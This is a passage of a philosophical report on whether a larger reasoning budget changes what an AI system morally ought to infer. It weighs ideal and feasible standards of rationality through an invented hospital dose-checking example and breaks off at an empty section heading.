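# Whether more reasoning compute raises what an AI system morally ought to work out

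## Background: reasoning budgets, evidence and the senses of "ought"

A language model such as Claude or GPT produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Given the same question and documents, the same model may reason for a few hundred tokens or for tens of thousands, and on hard problems the longer run often succeeds where the shorter one fails. Sometimes the answer matters morally, because a person or the model itself will act on it. Does a longer allowance raise what the model ought to have worked out? Do two systems with identical information and different allowances have different obligations? Human cases seldom isolate these questions, because people who think for longer usually pick up new information on the way, whereas a language model can reason for longer while its information stays fixed.

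### How a model spends computation on an answer

Inference-time compute (or "test-time compute") is the computation a trained model uses to answer, as distinct from the computation used to train it. A reasoning budget is a limit on how much the model may reason before it answers, usually counted in tokens. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, stresses that inference is more flexible than training. Ten times more training raises the cost of everything the model does, whereas a user can use a thousand times more inference on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy, intuitive one. Ord also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that a tenfold rise in inference compute improves performance about as much as a three- to tenfold rise in training compute, though the gains often flatten out after a few orders of magnitude.

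The simplest way to use the compute is to generate one longer chain of reasoning. Each new token depends on those before it, so the model can build on intermediate results or go back over a doubtful step. But it can correct an early misconception only by revising its own reasoning within that chain, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. Alternatively, a system can generate several complete attempts independently and choose one by majority vote, by an automatic check (such as running candidate programs on test cases) or by having a model judge them. Some products offer parallel reasoning as a special mode. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, described Google's as exploring several hypotheses at once. Hariri and colleagues also describe search over unfinished reasoning, in which a controller scores partial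 chains, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Many systems combine these methods.

Hariri and colleagues define a scaling curve, G(B), as the average quality of a system's output over a set of tasks at budget B, and they warn that quality need not rise with the budget. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of it falling. The study gave five low-cost reasoning models up to four times the allowance for a single answer. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 77 percent correct with one attempt to 87 percent when it wrote three and chose among them. On 100 programming problems, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public test examples gained 31 correct results across the five models and lost none. Writing three programs and asking the same model to pick one used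 more compute but scored 8.6 percentage points lower than a single attempt.

The reason was that the judging step sometimes returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues replayed the selection, keeping the first available program in those cases, the same programs produced a gain of 3.6 points. The models had already written correct answers, but the procedure had discarded them. Anyone who judges a case therefore needs to know how the system used its compute as well as how much it had.

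### Who fixes the amount

At the end of 2026, developers usually control how much a commercial model reasons by setting an effort level. OpenAI has seven levels, from "none" to "max", but each model supports only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, does not support "none". OpenAI's models write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. A separate "pro" mode does more work at whatever effort level the developer has chosen. Current Claude models have five levels, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* lists "high" as the default for most of them and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. It also advises that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain in capability by "high".

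These levels guide how much the model reasons but don't fix the amount. Anthropic calls effort a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget, and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes thinking levels as relative guidelines. Within a level, the model adjusts how much it reasons to each request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a simple factual question may trigger no reasoning, while a multistep mathematics problem triggers a lot.

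With a hard cap, the developer sets a maximum number of output tokens, covering both reasoning and answer, and generation stops there. OpenAI's models then return a response marked incomplete, sometimes before the user has received any visible text, so OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. "Budget forcing", a technique in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), instead inserts the marker that closes the reasoning once the model reaches its maximum, so that the model gives its best current answer. The technique can also make the model reason for longer by suppressing that marker and appending the word "Wait".

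More than one party can control how much a model reasons. A user picks an effort level in the app, and an operator, the business that builds a product on the model, sets levels and caps in its software. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* explains that an administrator on an enterprise plan can remove levels or preset the one on which new chats start. On the newest Claude models, app users can reduce thinking only by choosing a lower level, because the switch that turned it off has been removed. Whoever is responsible for a budget that proves too small, a model that a cap cut off at 400 tokens is in a different position from one that stopped there with thousands left.

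### Three senses of "ought"

Moral philosophers disagree about whether what a person ought to do depends on what she knows. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, distinguishes the positions with a case adapted from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is choosing among three drugs to treat John's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be best, and the evidence available to her indicates that C would be. So she ought to give A relative to the facts, B relative to her beliefs, and C relative to her evidence. The evidence-relative ought is what an agent ought to do given the evidence available to it, whatever the facts turn out to be.

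Zimmerman does not think that "ought" simply has three meanings here. Jill wants to know which drug to give, and an adviser who answers "A objectively, B subjectively, C prospectively" has not helped her. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, is more willing to accept the qualified senses but agrees that a person making a decision needs one sense that settles what to do. He thinks that sense depends on the evidence, and he counts Zimmerman as agreeing.

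Kiesewetter's argument there relies on Jackson's original version of the case. Drug A will very probably relieve John's complaint without fully curing it. One of the other two drugs would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Relative to all the facts, she ought to give the drug that would cure him. But the only drug she can responsibly give is A, which she knows is not the best one, so the fact-relative ought cannot guide her. The belief-relative ought has the opposite fault. As Kiesewetter observes, it seems to let an agent escape an obligation by failing to believe an inconvenient truth despite overwhelming evidence. This fault would be glaring in an AI system, since a system that never reasoned about a danger would have no belief about it and so would escape any obligation that depended on that belief. The rest of this report focuses on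 the evidence-relative ought.

### What "given the evidence" leaves out

Evidence-relative standards excuse ignorance of facts that the agent had no access to. It is much less clear whether they excuse a failure to work out what the available facts imply. Kiesewetter thinks of a person's available evidence as the facts she would take into account if she used her rational capacities appropriately, which raises the question of how much reasoning is appropriate. In 1955, Herbert Simon, the economist who founded the study of bounded rationality, asked for an account of behavior that fits two limits organisms actually have, their "access to information" and their "computational capacities" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*).

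The usual mathematics of evidence has room only for the limit on information. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and it adds the probabilities of propositions that exclude each other. Suppose that P entails Q. Then Q can be true in two mutually exclusive ways, together with P or without it, so

pr(Q) = pr(P) + pr(Q and not-P),

and pr(Q) can never be smaller than pr(P). A reasoner whose degrees of confidence obey the axioms is therefore at least as confident of every consequence of P as of P itself, however long the proof. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, states the full demand: certainty about all logical truths, equal confidence in logically equivalent propositions, and at least as much confidence in a consequence as in whatever it follows from. This is logical omniscience. Put in terms of plain belief, a logically omniscient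 agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes, including every logical truth.

Suppose a set of records, E, entails that a certain drug is dangerous, D. The probability of D given E is 1, whether a system has reasoned for a week or has not started. If "given the evidence" means this, the amount of computation makes no difference to what the evidence supports.

No real reasoner comes close to logical omniscience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about a person with just 140 logically independent beliefs. A brute-force check of their consistency must go through 2^140 combinations of true and false, about 1.4 × 10^42, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Other methods are often much faster, but none makes a reasoner logically omniscient. In *Decision Theory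 without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) therefore modeled agents who do not know all the logical or mathematical implications of what they know.

The evidence-relative ought can be read in two ways. On the ideal standard, an agent's obligations depend on everything its evidence entails or supports, whether or not the agent could work it out. On the feasible standard, they depend only on what the agent could work out from its evidence with the resources it has. Smithies draws a similar distinction for rational belief, between an ideal standard that requires omniscience and an ordinary one that allows for human limitations. Whether the ideal or the feasible standard should govern moral obligation is a separate dispute.

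### The dosing case

An invented example shows where the two standards differ. A hospital uses an AI system to confirm drug doses before a nurse gives them. One patient's long file includes the drug's data sheet, which sets a lower maximum dose for people whose kidneys clear the drug slowly and explains how to calculate clearance from age, weight and a blood value. Three clinics have recorded the patient's age, weight and blood value, each in a different part of the file. No single entry is alarming, but together with the data sheet they entail that the standard dose is dangerous for this patient. The system has all the facts it needs to discover this, but it has to put them together.

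The figures are stipulations. Two percent of such files hide a danger of this kind, and missing it costs 100 units of harm. When a file does hide one, the chance that the system finds it depends on the reasoning budget:

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Chance of finding a hidden danger |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.91 |

Two systems run the same trained model and receive the same file, but one is capped at 500 tokens and the other at 20,000. A system that reaches its cap gives its best current answer, as under budget forcing, rather than stopping without one. The example ignores false alarms and assumes that the chance of success rises with every increase in budget, though the real results that Yang and colleagues report are less regular.

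### What there is to judge

Suppose the system with 500 tokens confirms the standard dose. A critic could object to the act of confirming it, when the system might have refused or passed the file to a pharmacist. The critic could instead object to the conclusion that the dose is safe, which the file contradicts, or think that the system reasoned too little before it answered. Blame is a separate matter, and it may belong to someone other than the system.

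Verdicts on these can differ. Zimmerman imagines a Jill who throws a cloth over the drugs and picks one at random. Even if she happens to pick the best treatment, she has acted unreasonably. Similarly, a system that confirmed every dose without opening the file would avoid this kind of harm in 98 files out of 100, with no reasoning behind any of its answers. A defensible amount of thinking can also lead to a false conclusion, because every budget in the table sometimes misses the danger. Philosophers who tie "ought" to all the facts already separate it from blame. They hold that Jackson's Jill ought to give the perfect cure, but also that she would be blameworthy for not giving the merely adequate drug, since she would be gambling with John's life.

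The plea that a system "had only 500 tokens" might therefore answer one of these charges but not another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two true descriptions of young children: they cannot run a mile in under four minutes, and they are not excellent runners. The first reports a limit and the second applies a standard. A 500-token cap is a limit, so we need a further premise to conclude anything from it about the right standard.

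"The model ought to have noticed" can be read in two ways. It can attribute an obligation to the model as an agent that does right or wrong on its own account, though one may well doubt that any present system is such an agent. It can also express a standard to which the model's makers should hold it, as when an engineer says that a smoke detector ought to sound within thirty seconds. The detector has no duties, but if it doesn't sound, it has failed and somebody has to fix it.

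The question about compute arises on both readings. If the model is an agent, the question is whether its obligations extend to everything the file entails or only to what it could work out in 500 tokens. If it is a product, the people who write its tests have to decide whether the system with the small cap fails if it misses the danger, and whether the system with 20,000 tokens should face a stricter pass mark on the same file. The readings differ on blame, since only people can be blamed on the second.

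## Choosing the standard: everything the evidence entails, or what the system could infer

If the system with 500 tokens confirms the standard dose, it has failed to combine facts that were all in the dosing file. That is a failure to do what it ought by the ideal standard, but it may not be by the feasible one. Philosophers have debated which standard to use for decades, but mostly for rational belief, so their arguments need a further premise to support any conclusion about morality.

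### The case for the ideal standard

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two people, Kelly and Cherry. Kelly knows that being near a grizzly cub is dangerous and that one is near her, but she doesn't put these together and conclude that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that being near a grizzly cub is dangerous, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither believes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly, because Cherry just lacks a fact. Smithies defends Christensen's argument in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* and concludes that ignorance of facts is compatible with rationality in a way that ignorance of logic is not. A dosing system that never received the blood value would be like Cherry, while both of the systems that did receive it are like Kelly if they confirm the dose.

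Critics object that knowing every logical truth may be an ideal, but so is knowing every truth about the world, and nobody calls people irrational for falling short of that. Smithies replies that a demon who feeds you false sensory experiences gives you many false beliefs but leaves you as rational as before, whereas one who makes contradictions seem true to you damages your rationality itself.

Kelly's inference takes only one step, whereas the proof of a hard theorem may take thousands. Christensen connects the two by calling logical omniscience the "limiting case" of avoiding mistakes like hers. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, rejects that conclusion but states the reasoning behind it more exactly. Logicians have proof systems for first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") that allow only simple steps and are still complete, so some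 finite chain of those steps leads from a set of premises to each of its consequences. If someone believes the premises but not the conclusion, the chain has a first line they do not believe, where they failed to take a simple step from things they did believe. If rationality requires every simple step, then anyone who is not logically omniscient has broken a requirement of rationality.

To recognize the danger in the dosing file, the system has to follow a similar chain of steps, none of them hard. It has to find three numbers, put them into the formula on the data sheet, compare the result with a threshold and read off the lower maximum dose.

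Christensen accepts that no human being could meet the full requirement, but he argues that "not all evaluation need be circumscribed by the abilities of the evaluated." He points out that no living player can play ideal chess. Garry Kasparov is a very good player who falls short of it, and everyone understands what "falls short" means there without thinking that he has done something wrong.

Smithies distinguishes two senses of "ought". In the thin sense, a standard creates requirements for everyone to whom it applies, whether or not they can meet them. A chef ought to make delicious food, and a juggler ought to keep the balls in the air, even on days when they can't. In the thick sense, an obligation is something other people can fairly hold you responsible for meeting, and it depends on your capacities. Logical omniscience is an obligation only in the thin sense, so nobody can blame you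 for failing to believe some of the things you ought to believe.

Smithies also defines the standard for limited agents in terms of the ideal. A limited agent should take the option that an ideally rational agent would rank highest among those the limited agent could take on the basis of good enough reasoning. This may not be what an ideal agent would do. Suppose you have proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times, and someone offers you a bet in which you win a nickel if the proof is right and lose your house if it is wrong. An ideal reasoner would take the bet, because the theorem is certain. For you the bet would be reckless, and you should refuse it, because you sometimes make mistakes that survive checking. Similarly, someone who faces 50 theorems and 50 negated theorems, all too complicated to tell apart, should be 50 percent confident of each, although raising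 her confidence in any theorem or lowering it in any negated theorem would bring her closer to the ideal.

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum defends logical omniscience against four objections. One is that there are infinitely many logical truths, and nobody has room for infinitely many beliefs. He therefore requires certainty in a logical truth only of those who take some attitude to it. This doesn't help a system in a hospital, where a nurse's question forces it to take some attitude to the dose. Another objection is that missing a truth is no failing if the truth is too obscure. Titelbaum is willing to restrict the requirement to truths that are obvious or accessible enough, but adds that the objector, who introduced the idea of accessibility, has as much responsibility as anyone to explain it.

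He finds the other two objections harder. One is that rationality governs how attitudes fit together and should not dictate an attitude to any single proposition. The other is the complaint about special treatment, which the philosopher Daniel Garber put vividly. Why should it be worse not to know the least prime above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds? Part of Titelbaum's answer is that the rules about single propositions and the rules about how attitudes fit together can't be separated. Take a group made up only of humans, let A be "everyone in it is mortal" and let S be "Socrates, who is in it, is mortal". By the ordinary laws of probability,

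pr(A) − pr(S) = pr(A and not-S) − pr(S and not-A).

A logically omniscient reasoner gives "A and not-S" a probability of zero, so she is never more confident of A than of S. If a reasoner is instead allowed a small doubt, c, about whether A entails S, then pr(A and not-S) = c, and her confidence in A may exceed her confidence in S by as much as c. She may then be surer that everyone is mortal (A) than that Socrates is (S) without violating the theory. Likewise, a system in the hospital case could be certain of every entry in the file and only 1 − c confident of the danger that the entries entail. A theory that permits doubt about logical truths therefore also permits Kelly's reasoning.

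This is a good argument against dropping logical omniscience altogether, but not for keeping all of it. Garber himself built a system that allows doubt about first-order logic but requires certainty about the simpler logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Titelbaum takes no position on whether the objections from limited capacity and limited reach succeed. His restriction to accessible truths brings the requirement close to the feasible standard.

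### The case for the feasible standard

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested loosening the rules of probability instead of treating them as an unreachable ideal. Under his rules, a reasoner must give a logical truth a probability of 1 only when she knows it is one, and must add the probabilities of two propositions only when she knows that they exclude each other. Mathematicians who had some doubt about Fermat's last theorem before anyone proved it therefore didn't violate these rules.

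Dogramaci adopts the proposal but replaces "knows" with "is in a position to know", because otherwise people could escape a requirement by refusing to believe the obvious. His rule for entailment is that if you have considered p and q, or ought to have, and you can know that p is not true unless q is, you should be at least as confident of q as of p. He assumes that people can know what follows by a simple step but cannot know a remote consequence without a proof, so Kelly breaks the rule but the mathematicians did not.

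How compute matters depends on what "can know" means, which Dogramaci doesn't analyze. This lets a defender of the ideal standard bring back the chain argument. If you can know whatever follows by one simple step, then once you have taken that step you can know whatever follows by the next, and with enough time you can know the theorem. So the rule excuses nobody unless "can" includes a specific limit on time or on the number of steps. Any such limit looks arbitrary for human beings, but a hard cap on a model's reasoning at least provides a definite number.

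Christopher Cherniak made the best-known case that such limits belong in the theory. His calculation about the 140 beliefs shows that no physical reasoner could check all its beliefs for consistency by brute force. Cherniak (1983) worked instead with a theory of "minimal, as opposed to ideal, rationality", which treats facts about human memory as part of its subject rather than abstracting them away as defects. Some inferences are less feasible than others for a given kind of creature, and it can be rational while missing the hard ones.

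According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of idealization often reply that physicists also start from idealizations, such as frictionless planes, and that we can likewise use a theory of ideal reasoners to judge which reasoning is better. On this view, an adult who checks more of her beliefs for consistency is more rational than a child who checks few. But the encyclopedia also notes that physicists later add friction, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. *The Universality of Logic* defends a different reply, that every rational creature has certain logical abilities. If that is right, no correct theory of feasibility can class those abilities as too difficult, so no rational agent can be excused from this minimum on the grounds of limited capacity.

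Cherniak's number shows that nobody can check everything, but it doesn't settle whether a given reasoner could have made the one check that mattered. In the dosing file, the danger takes only a handful of steps to infer.

Gilbert Harman objects that most inferences are not worth making. "Birds fly" entails "birds fly or the moon is cheese," and a mind that drew such conclusions would fill up with useless beliefs. His rule is to avoid clutter. But he added that if you are interested in a question, or ought to be, and you recognize that something you believe settles it, you must draw the conclusion. Dogramaci complains that people often forget this proviso, and thinks it explains Kelly's mistake without appealing to logical omniscience. She ought to care whether she is in danger, but has no such reason to care about Fermat's theorem. Harman's view also undermines the analogy with chess, because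 a chess player has to move on every turn, while a believer can usually decline to form an opinion.

A system can usually withhold judgment, but not when a nurse is waiting for it to confirm a dose. It ought to care whether the dose is dangerous, so it isn't excused by the clutter rule, which only exempts a system from inferring things it has no reason to care about. The rule does break the chain of simple steps leading to Fermat's theorem, but every step here, including the patient's kidney clearance, bears on a question the system ought to care about. The small system's remaining excuse is that it did not know where to look. Each step is easy once the right entries are side by side, but the system had to find three entries in a long file, none of which looks alarming, and that search takes tokens.

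Dogramaci also argues from two possible meanings of "ideal thinker". The term might mean a thinker we describe by ignoring some real constraints, as physicists ignore friction. That makes a theory easier to write but gives no reason to accept its odd results as true. It might instead mean someone who perfectly obeys every norm of rationality, which is what Smithies means. Such a thinker would have unlimited speed and memory only if some norm of rationality demanded them, and Dogramaci says that "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality. Someone who obeyed it perfectly would be an ideally fast calculator, just as someone who danced at the greatest possible speed would be an ideally fast dancer, which is not something anyone ought to be. Dogramaci admits that he can't derive this from firmer premises and is appealing to his readers' grasp of the concept.

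Smithies holds that the logical facts themselves justify certainty in every logical truth, and that rationality requires belief wherever there is enough justification. This requirement concerns what a thinker believes, not how quickly she reached the belief, so Smithies can deny that his view requires anyone to hurry. Dogramaci replies that justification may permit a belief without requiring it. On a busy pavement you could form thousands of justified beliefs about what you see, and you are not irrational if you don't form most of them. This seems right to me about idle beliefs, but it has little bearing on a system with a duty to answer.

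Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, gives another argument that ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience, this one based on evidence about one's own mistakes. Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, has written a flawless proof that L is a logical truth. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning. It would be dogmatic of her to ignore this, so she should become less confident of L. Skipper argues that this holds even if Dr. Smart never makes logical errors, because whether she is infallible is an empirical question, and she has strong (though misleading) evidence that her reasoning failed. If Skipper is right, a perfectly rational agent can be uncertain of a logical truth.

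On Smithies's view, an infallible Dr. Smart should think that her proof is probably flawed but that L is certainly true. Skipper objects that she would then have to regard herself as lucky, since flawed proofs do not usually lead to true conclusions, and after many such episodes she would have to believe in an incredible run of luck. Christensen instead allows that ideals can conflict. Dr. Smart cannot at once obey logic, follow her evidence and keep her beliefs in line with her view of what she should believe, so she will fall short whatever she does. Skipper replies that she plainly should give up her certainty about L, and that a theory on which all three options are equally defective misses this.

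Skipper assumes that evidence about one's own reliability bears on what one should believe, which some philosophers, including Titelbaum, deny. The argument is also an objection only to requiring certainty, so it is still true that the dosing file entails a danger. In practice, the argument implies that a reasoner who knows how often it makes mistakes should take that into account.

### Two attempts to keep both standards

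De Benedetto and Marra (2024), in *Logical norms as defeasible obligations*, think the dispute rests on confusing defeasible obligations with all-things-considered ones. Logic obliges us to believe what follows from our beliefs, but other obligations can override this one, just as an emergency can override a promise to meet a friend. Reasoners also have obligations to save time, effort, memory and computing power, and to protect their most central beliefs from needless revision. What someone ought to believe all things considered depends on how these obligations weigh against each other, and "ought implies can" applies only to that final judgment.

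De Benedetto and Marra distinguish an overridden obligation, which still has some force, from a mere reason. If a visit would please your friend, you have a reason to go, but you do nothing wrong by staying home. If you had an obligation to go and something more important kept you away, you have still left a duty undone. They apply this distinction to an author who believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. If the book has three easy sentences, she ought to believe all of them together. If it has a thousand, she can't consider them all together, so she should be modest about whether they are all true.

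Their account has no procedure for the weighing, and they grant that some conflicts may have no resolution. It also fits some shortages of compute better than others. A model that stops at 400 tokens with thousands left has given up accuracy to save effort, and one can ask whether that was a good trade. There is no such trade to assess when a model reaches a hard cap. If that model has no final obligation to find the danger, the reason is that it could not find it, rather than that saving compute justified stopping.

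Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* reconciles the two standards through the meaning of "ought". On a widely used theory in linguistics, the truth of an "ought" sentence depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on which circumstances the speaker treats as fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both sentences are true under the same library rules. The second speaker treats the time and Kerry's location as fixed, which rules out the possibilities in which she arrives on time. Carr thinks ideal and feasible standards of rationality are related in the same way. They share a ranking, but the feasible standard holds some of the thinker's limitations fixed.

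So far this resembles Smithies's method of excluding the options beyond an agent's reach. Carr adds that the feasible standard is partly a matter of convention. People excuse slow thinking and poor memory but not prejudice or an inflated opinion of one's own driving, although all four are human limitations that practice can reduce. She finds no principled line between the limitations that lower the standard and those that count as failing to meet it. Convention can also make the feasible standard stricter than the ideal. If someone jumps straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares, the inference is valid, but people would ordinarily treat it as a lucky guess.

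Carr concludes that only the ideal standard is free of arbitrary choices. That is a reason to study it, but hardly a reason to judge limited agents by it alone. In the dosing case, the choice of what to hold fixed is also less arbitrary than in her examples, because it depends on whose decision we are judging. We hold the cap fixed when we ask what the system ought to do, because the system cannot lift it, but not when we ask what the operator ought to do, because the operator set the cap and can lift it.

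### From rational belief to moral obligation

Even if Christensen and Smithies are right that any shortfall in logic makes a belief less than ideally rational, it does not follow that the small system morally ought to have refused the dose. Their claim is about what a perfect reasoner would believe, and it would take a further argument to show what a limited agent must do.

"Ought implies can" does not settle the matter either. The small system is able to refuse, since a refusal takes one word, but it can't reliably make the danger in the file its reason for refusing. Carr regards it as uncontroversial that moral obligations vary with individual ability. Her example is that Jeff Bezos may be obliged to give away $123 billion while her readers are not. But her readers don't have that much to give, whereas the small system could give the right answer if it knew which one it was.

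To get from limited reasoning to limited obligation, one needs the premise that a moral "ought" must be able to guide the agent who faces the choice. The argument then runs:

1. What an agent morally ought to do depends only on considerations that could guide its choice.
2. A consideration can guide an agent's choice only if the agent could work it out in time with the resources it has.
3. With 500 tokens, the system could not reliably work out that the file entails a danger.
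4. So the entailed danger does not make it the case that the system morally ought to refuse.

The case of Jill gives the first premise some support. She can't tell which of two drugs would cure her patient and which would kill him, so the fact that a particular drug is the cure doesn't help her decide. Anyone who excuses Jill for this reason has to explain why the small system is different. It can't work out what the file entails within 500 tokens, so that entailment doesn't help it decide either.

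A defender of the ideal standard will say that Jill is like Cherry, who lacks a fact, while the system is like Kelly, who has the facts and fails to use them. But Kelly is a poor comparison for a system under a tight cap, because she needed only a moment's thought to realize that she was in danger. If the inference had taken an hour and the mother bear had been thirty seconds away, few people would say that she ought to have run because of it. The example shows only that failing to reason can be a fault when there is a chance to reason.

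Taken strictly, though, the guidance premise can rule out the feasible standard too, because an agent may be unable to work out, within its budget, how best to use that budget. A stricter demand for guidance would leave only what the agent already believes, so it could escape an obligation by not thinking. The premise should therefore require only that an agent using its resources well would reliably arrive at what the standard demands, even if it couldn't prove that it was using them well.

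Limiting obligations to what an agent could infer may also excuse too much. A doctor whose prejudice keeps her from taking some patients' symptoms seriously may be unable, on the day, to draw the right conclusion, but few would accept that this reduces her obligations. Carr's problem of which limitations to hold fixed therefore arises in ethics too, and the guidance premise alone does not solve it. The premise is most plausible when the agent simply lacks time or computation, and much less plausible when the limitation is a bad habit of thought that the agent could have corrected or that amounts to not caring.

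With those restrictions the step seems sound, and the feasible standard is the better account of what a limited agent morally ought to do. The ideal standard is still useful for evaluation. Smithies's chef ought to make delicious food whether or not he can, and in the same thin sense a dose checker ought to catch every danger that its files reveal. This is a natural specification for a product. Engineers can use it to identify wrong answers and see how much room there is for improvement, though it can't guide a system with 500 tokens in deciding what to do next.

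### What follows for the two systems

| View | System with 500 tokens | System with 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal standard | Ought to conclude that the dose is dangerous | Ought to conclude the same |
| Feasible standard | Has no obligation to reach that conclusion | Ought to reach it |
| De Benedetto and Marra | Has a defeasible obligation to reach it, which its limits defeat | Has the same obligation, which stands unless something outweighs it |
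| Carr | Ought to reach it if we ignore the cap, but not if we hold the cap fixed | Ought to reach it on either reading |

Under the ideal standard, the extra 19,500 tokens raise the chance of meeting the obligation from 0.1 to 0.9 but don't change the obligation itself. The large system also violates it when it gets a dangerous file wrong, which happens with one in ten. Under the feasible standard, the extra tokens create an obligation that the small system did not have.

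Under the feasible standard, the small system is not entitled to be confident that the dose is safe. If 200 of 10,000 files hide a danger, the small system finds 20 of the dangers and misses 180. Of the 9,980 files in which it finds nothing, 1.8 percent are dangerous, compared with 2 percent of all the files. The large system misses only 20, so 0.2 percent of the 9,820 files in which it finds nothing are dangerous. A small system that knew its own record would be in something like Dr. Smart's position, and it ought to treat its failure to find a danger as very weak evidence that there is none. Reaching that conclusion takes few tokens, so a tight cap does not excuse the system from reaching it. As the house bet also shows, a reasoner may have to be more cautious when we require less inference from it.

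The table is easy to fill in because 0.1 and 0.9 are far apart. A system with 5,000 tokens would be harder to classify, because it would find the danger six times in ten. Whether it "could" have drawn the conclusion depends on how reliably a system must reach a conclusion to count as able to draw it, and none of these philosophers says how reliably.

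## Establishing what a budget puts within reach

When the dosing system with 5,000 tokens misses a hidden danger, we need to establish whether it could have worked the danger out. A conclusion is within a system's reach if the system would draw it reliably enough when it used its budget well. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "reliably enough" and "well". Logicians, who have done most of the formal work, started with the simpler question of how many steps a conclusion takes.

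### Counting steps

In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper describe a reasoner by a set of inference rules, R, and the maximum number of times, n, it can apply them. A conclusion is trivial for that reasoner if it follows from the reasoner's beliefs in at most n applications of those rules.

If a competent reasoner had to believe every trivial consequence of its beliefs, the chain argument for the ideal standard would apply again, and the reasoner would have to be logically omniscient even if n were only 1.

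Bjerring and Skipper escape this result by distinguishing what a reasoner believes from what it can come to believe. They write ⟨n⟩Bq for "the reasoner believes q after some n steps of reasoning". The first line of a proof then takes one step and the second takes two, so the count no longer starts again at every line. Their main theorem gives the rule for adding up. If q follows from premises p₁ to pₖ in n steps, and the reasoner can reach each premise pᵢ in mᵢ steps, it can reach q in

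m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ + n steps.

For example, a reasoner that needs one step to reach "p", two to reach "if p then q" and one to combine them needs four steps to reach "q". With a budget of three, it would reach both premises but not the conclusion. In the dosing file, finding the danger takes six steps, counting three for finding the entries and three for the calculation, the comparison and the maximum dose. A system that stopped after five would have worked out that this patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly, but not the maximum dose.

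⟨n⟩Bq is a weak condition because it requires only that some chain of n steps leads to q, and a reasoner can easily spend its n steps on other chains. Bjerring and Skipper also define what a reasoner believes whichever n steps it takes, but this is only what it believed already, since it might spend all its steps re-deriving its own beliefs. So their logic can describe a reasoner that always picks the right path or one that we can't count on to make any progress, while a system that uses its budget well is somewhere in between.

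### Charging for each step

Steps also differ in difficulty. Psychologists have found that people manage modus ponens (from "if p then q" and "p", infer "q") more easily than modus tollens (from "if p then q" and "not q", infer "not p"). In *The Effort of Reasoning*, Solaki (2022) therefore specifies how much of each of several resources, such as time and memory, each rule uses. The reasoner starts with a certain amount of each resource, uses some at each step, and can apply a rule only if enough of every resource remains. Solaki prefers this to a fixed limit on the number of steps, which she considers arbitrary.

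Her example is a version of the muddy children puzzle. Two children, a and b, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if she is. Child b says no. Child a knows that if she herself were clean, b would have seen a clean forehead, worked out that she was the muddy one and not said no. From this, a can infer in two steps that she is muddy:

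1. "If I am clean, b does not say no" becomes "if b says no, I am muddy". This is transposition, and it costs 5 units of time and 2 of memory.
2. b said no, so "I am muddy". This is modus ponens, and it costs 2 units of time and 2 of memory.

Solaki gives the child 5 units of time and 7 of memory. The first step leaves her with (5, 7) − (5, 2) = (0, 5). She has plenty of memory left but no time, so she never takes the second step, although it is easier. The whole derivation takes 7 units of time and 4 of memory. A child with exactly that much would finish it, despite having less memory than the child who failed. Similarly, a larger token budget does not help a model if the file is too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

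A reasoner may also lack the rule it needs. In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Solaki describes Alice, who knows that any card with an even number on one side is red on the other. When she sees a brown card, she needs modus tollens to conclude that its number is odd, but she may have too little time to apply it or may never have learned it. Her failure looks the same in both cases, but more time would help only in the first. Raising the budget and checking whether performance improves can distinguish them. In the dosing case, success rises only from 0.9 at 20,000 tokens to 0.91 at 100,000, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain most of the dangers the system still misses at 20,000.

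Solaki leaves it to experiments to determine how much capacity each step uses. That would be hard to list for a language model, which can take the same step in ten tokens or in two hundred. Reading can also use capacity. Solaki allows for "effortful" announcements, which use up capacity when the reasoner takes them in, and most of the dosing system's effort probably goes into noticing which three entries matter. In practice, a judge has to measure how often whole runs succeed.

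### Why more compute extends reach unevenly

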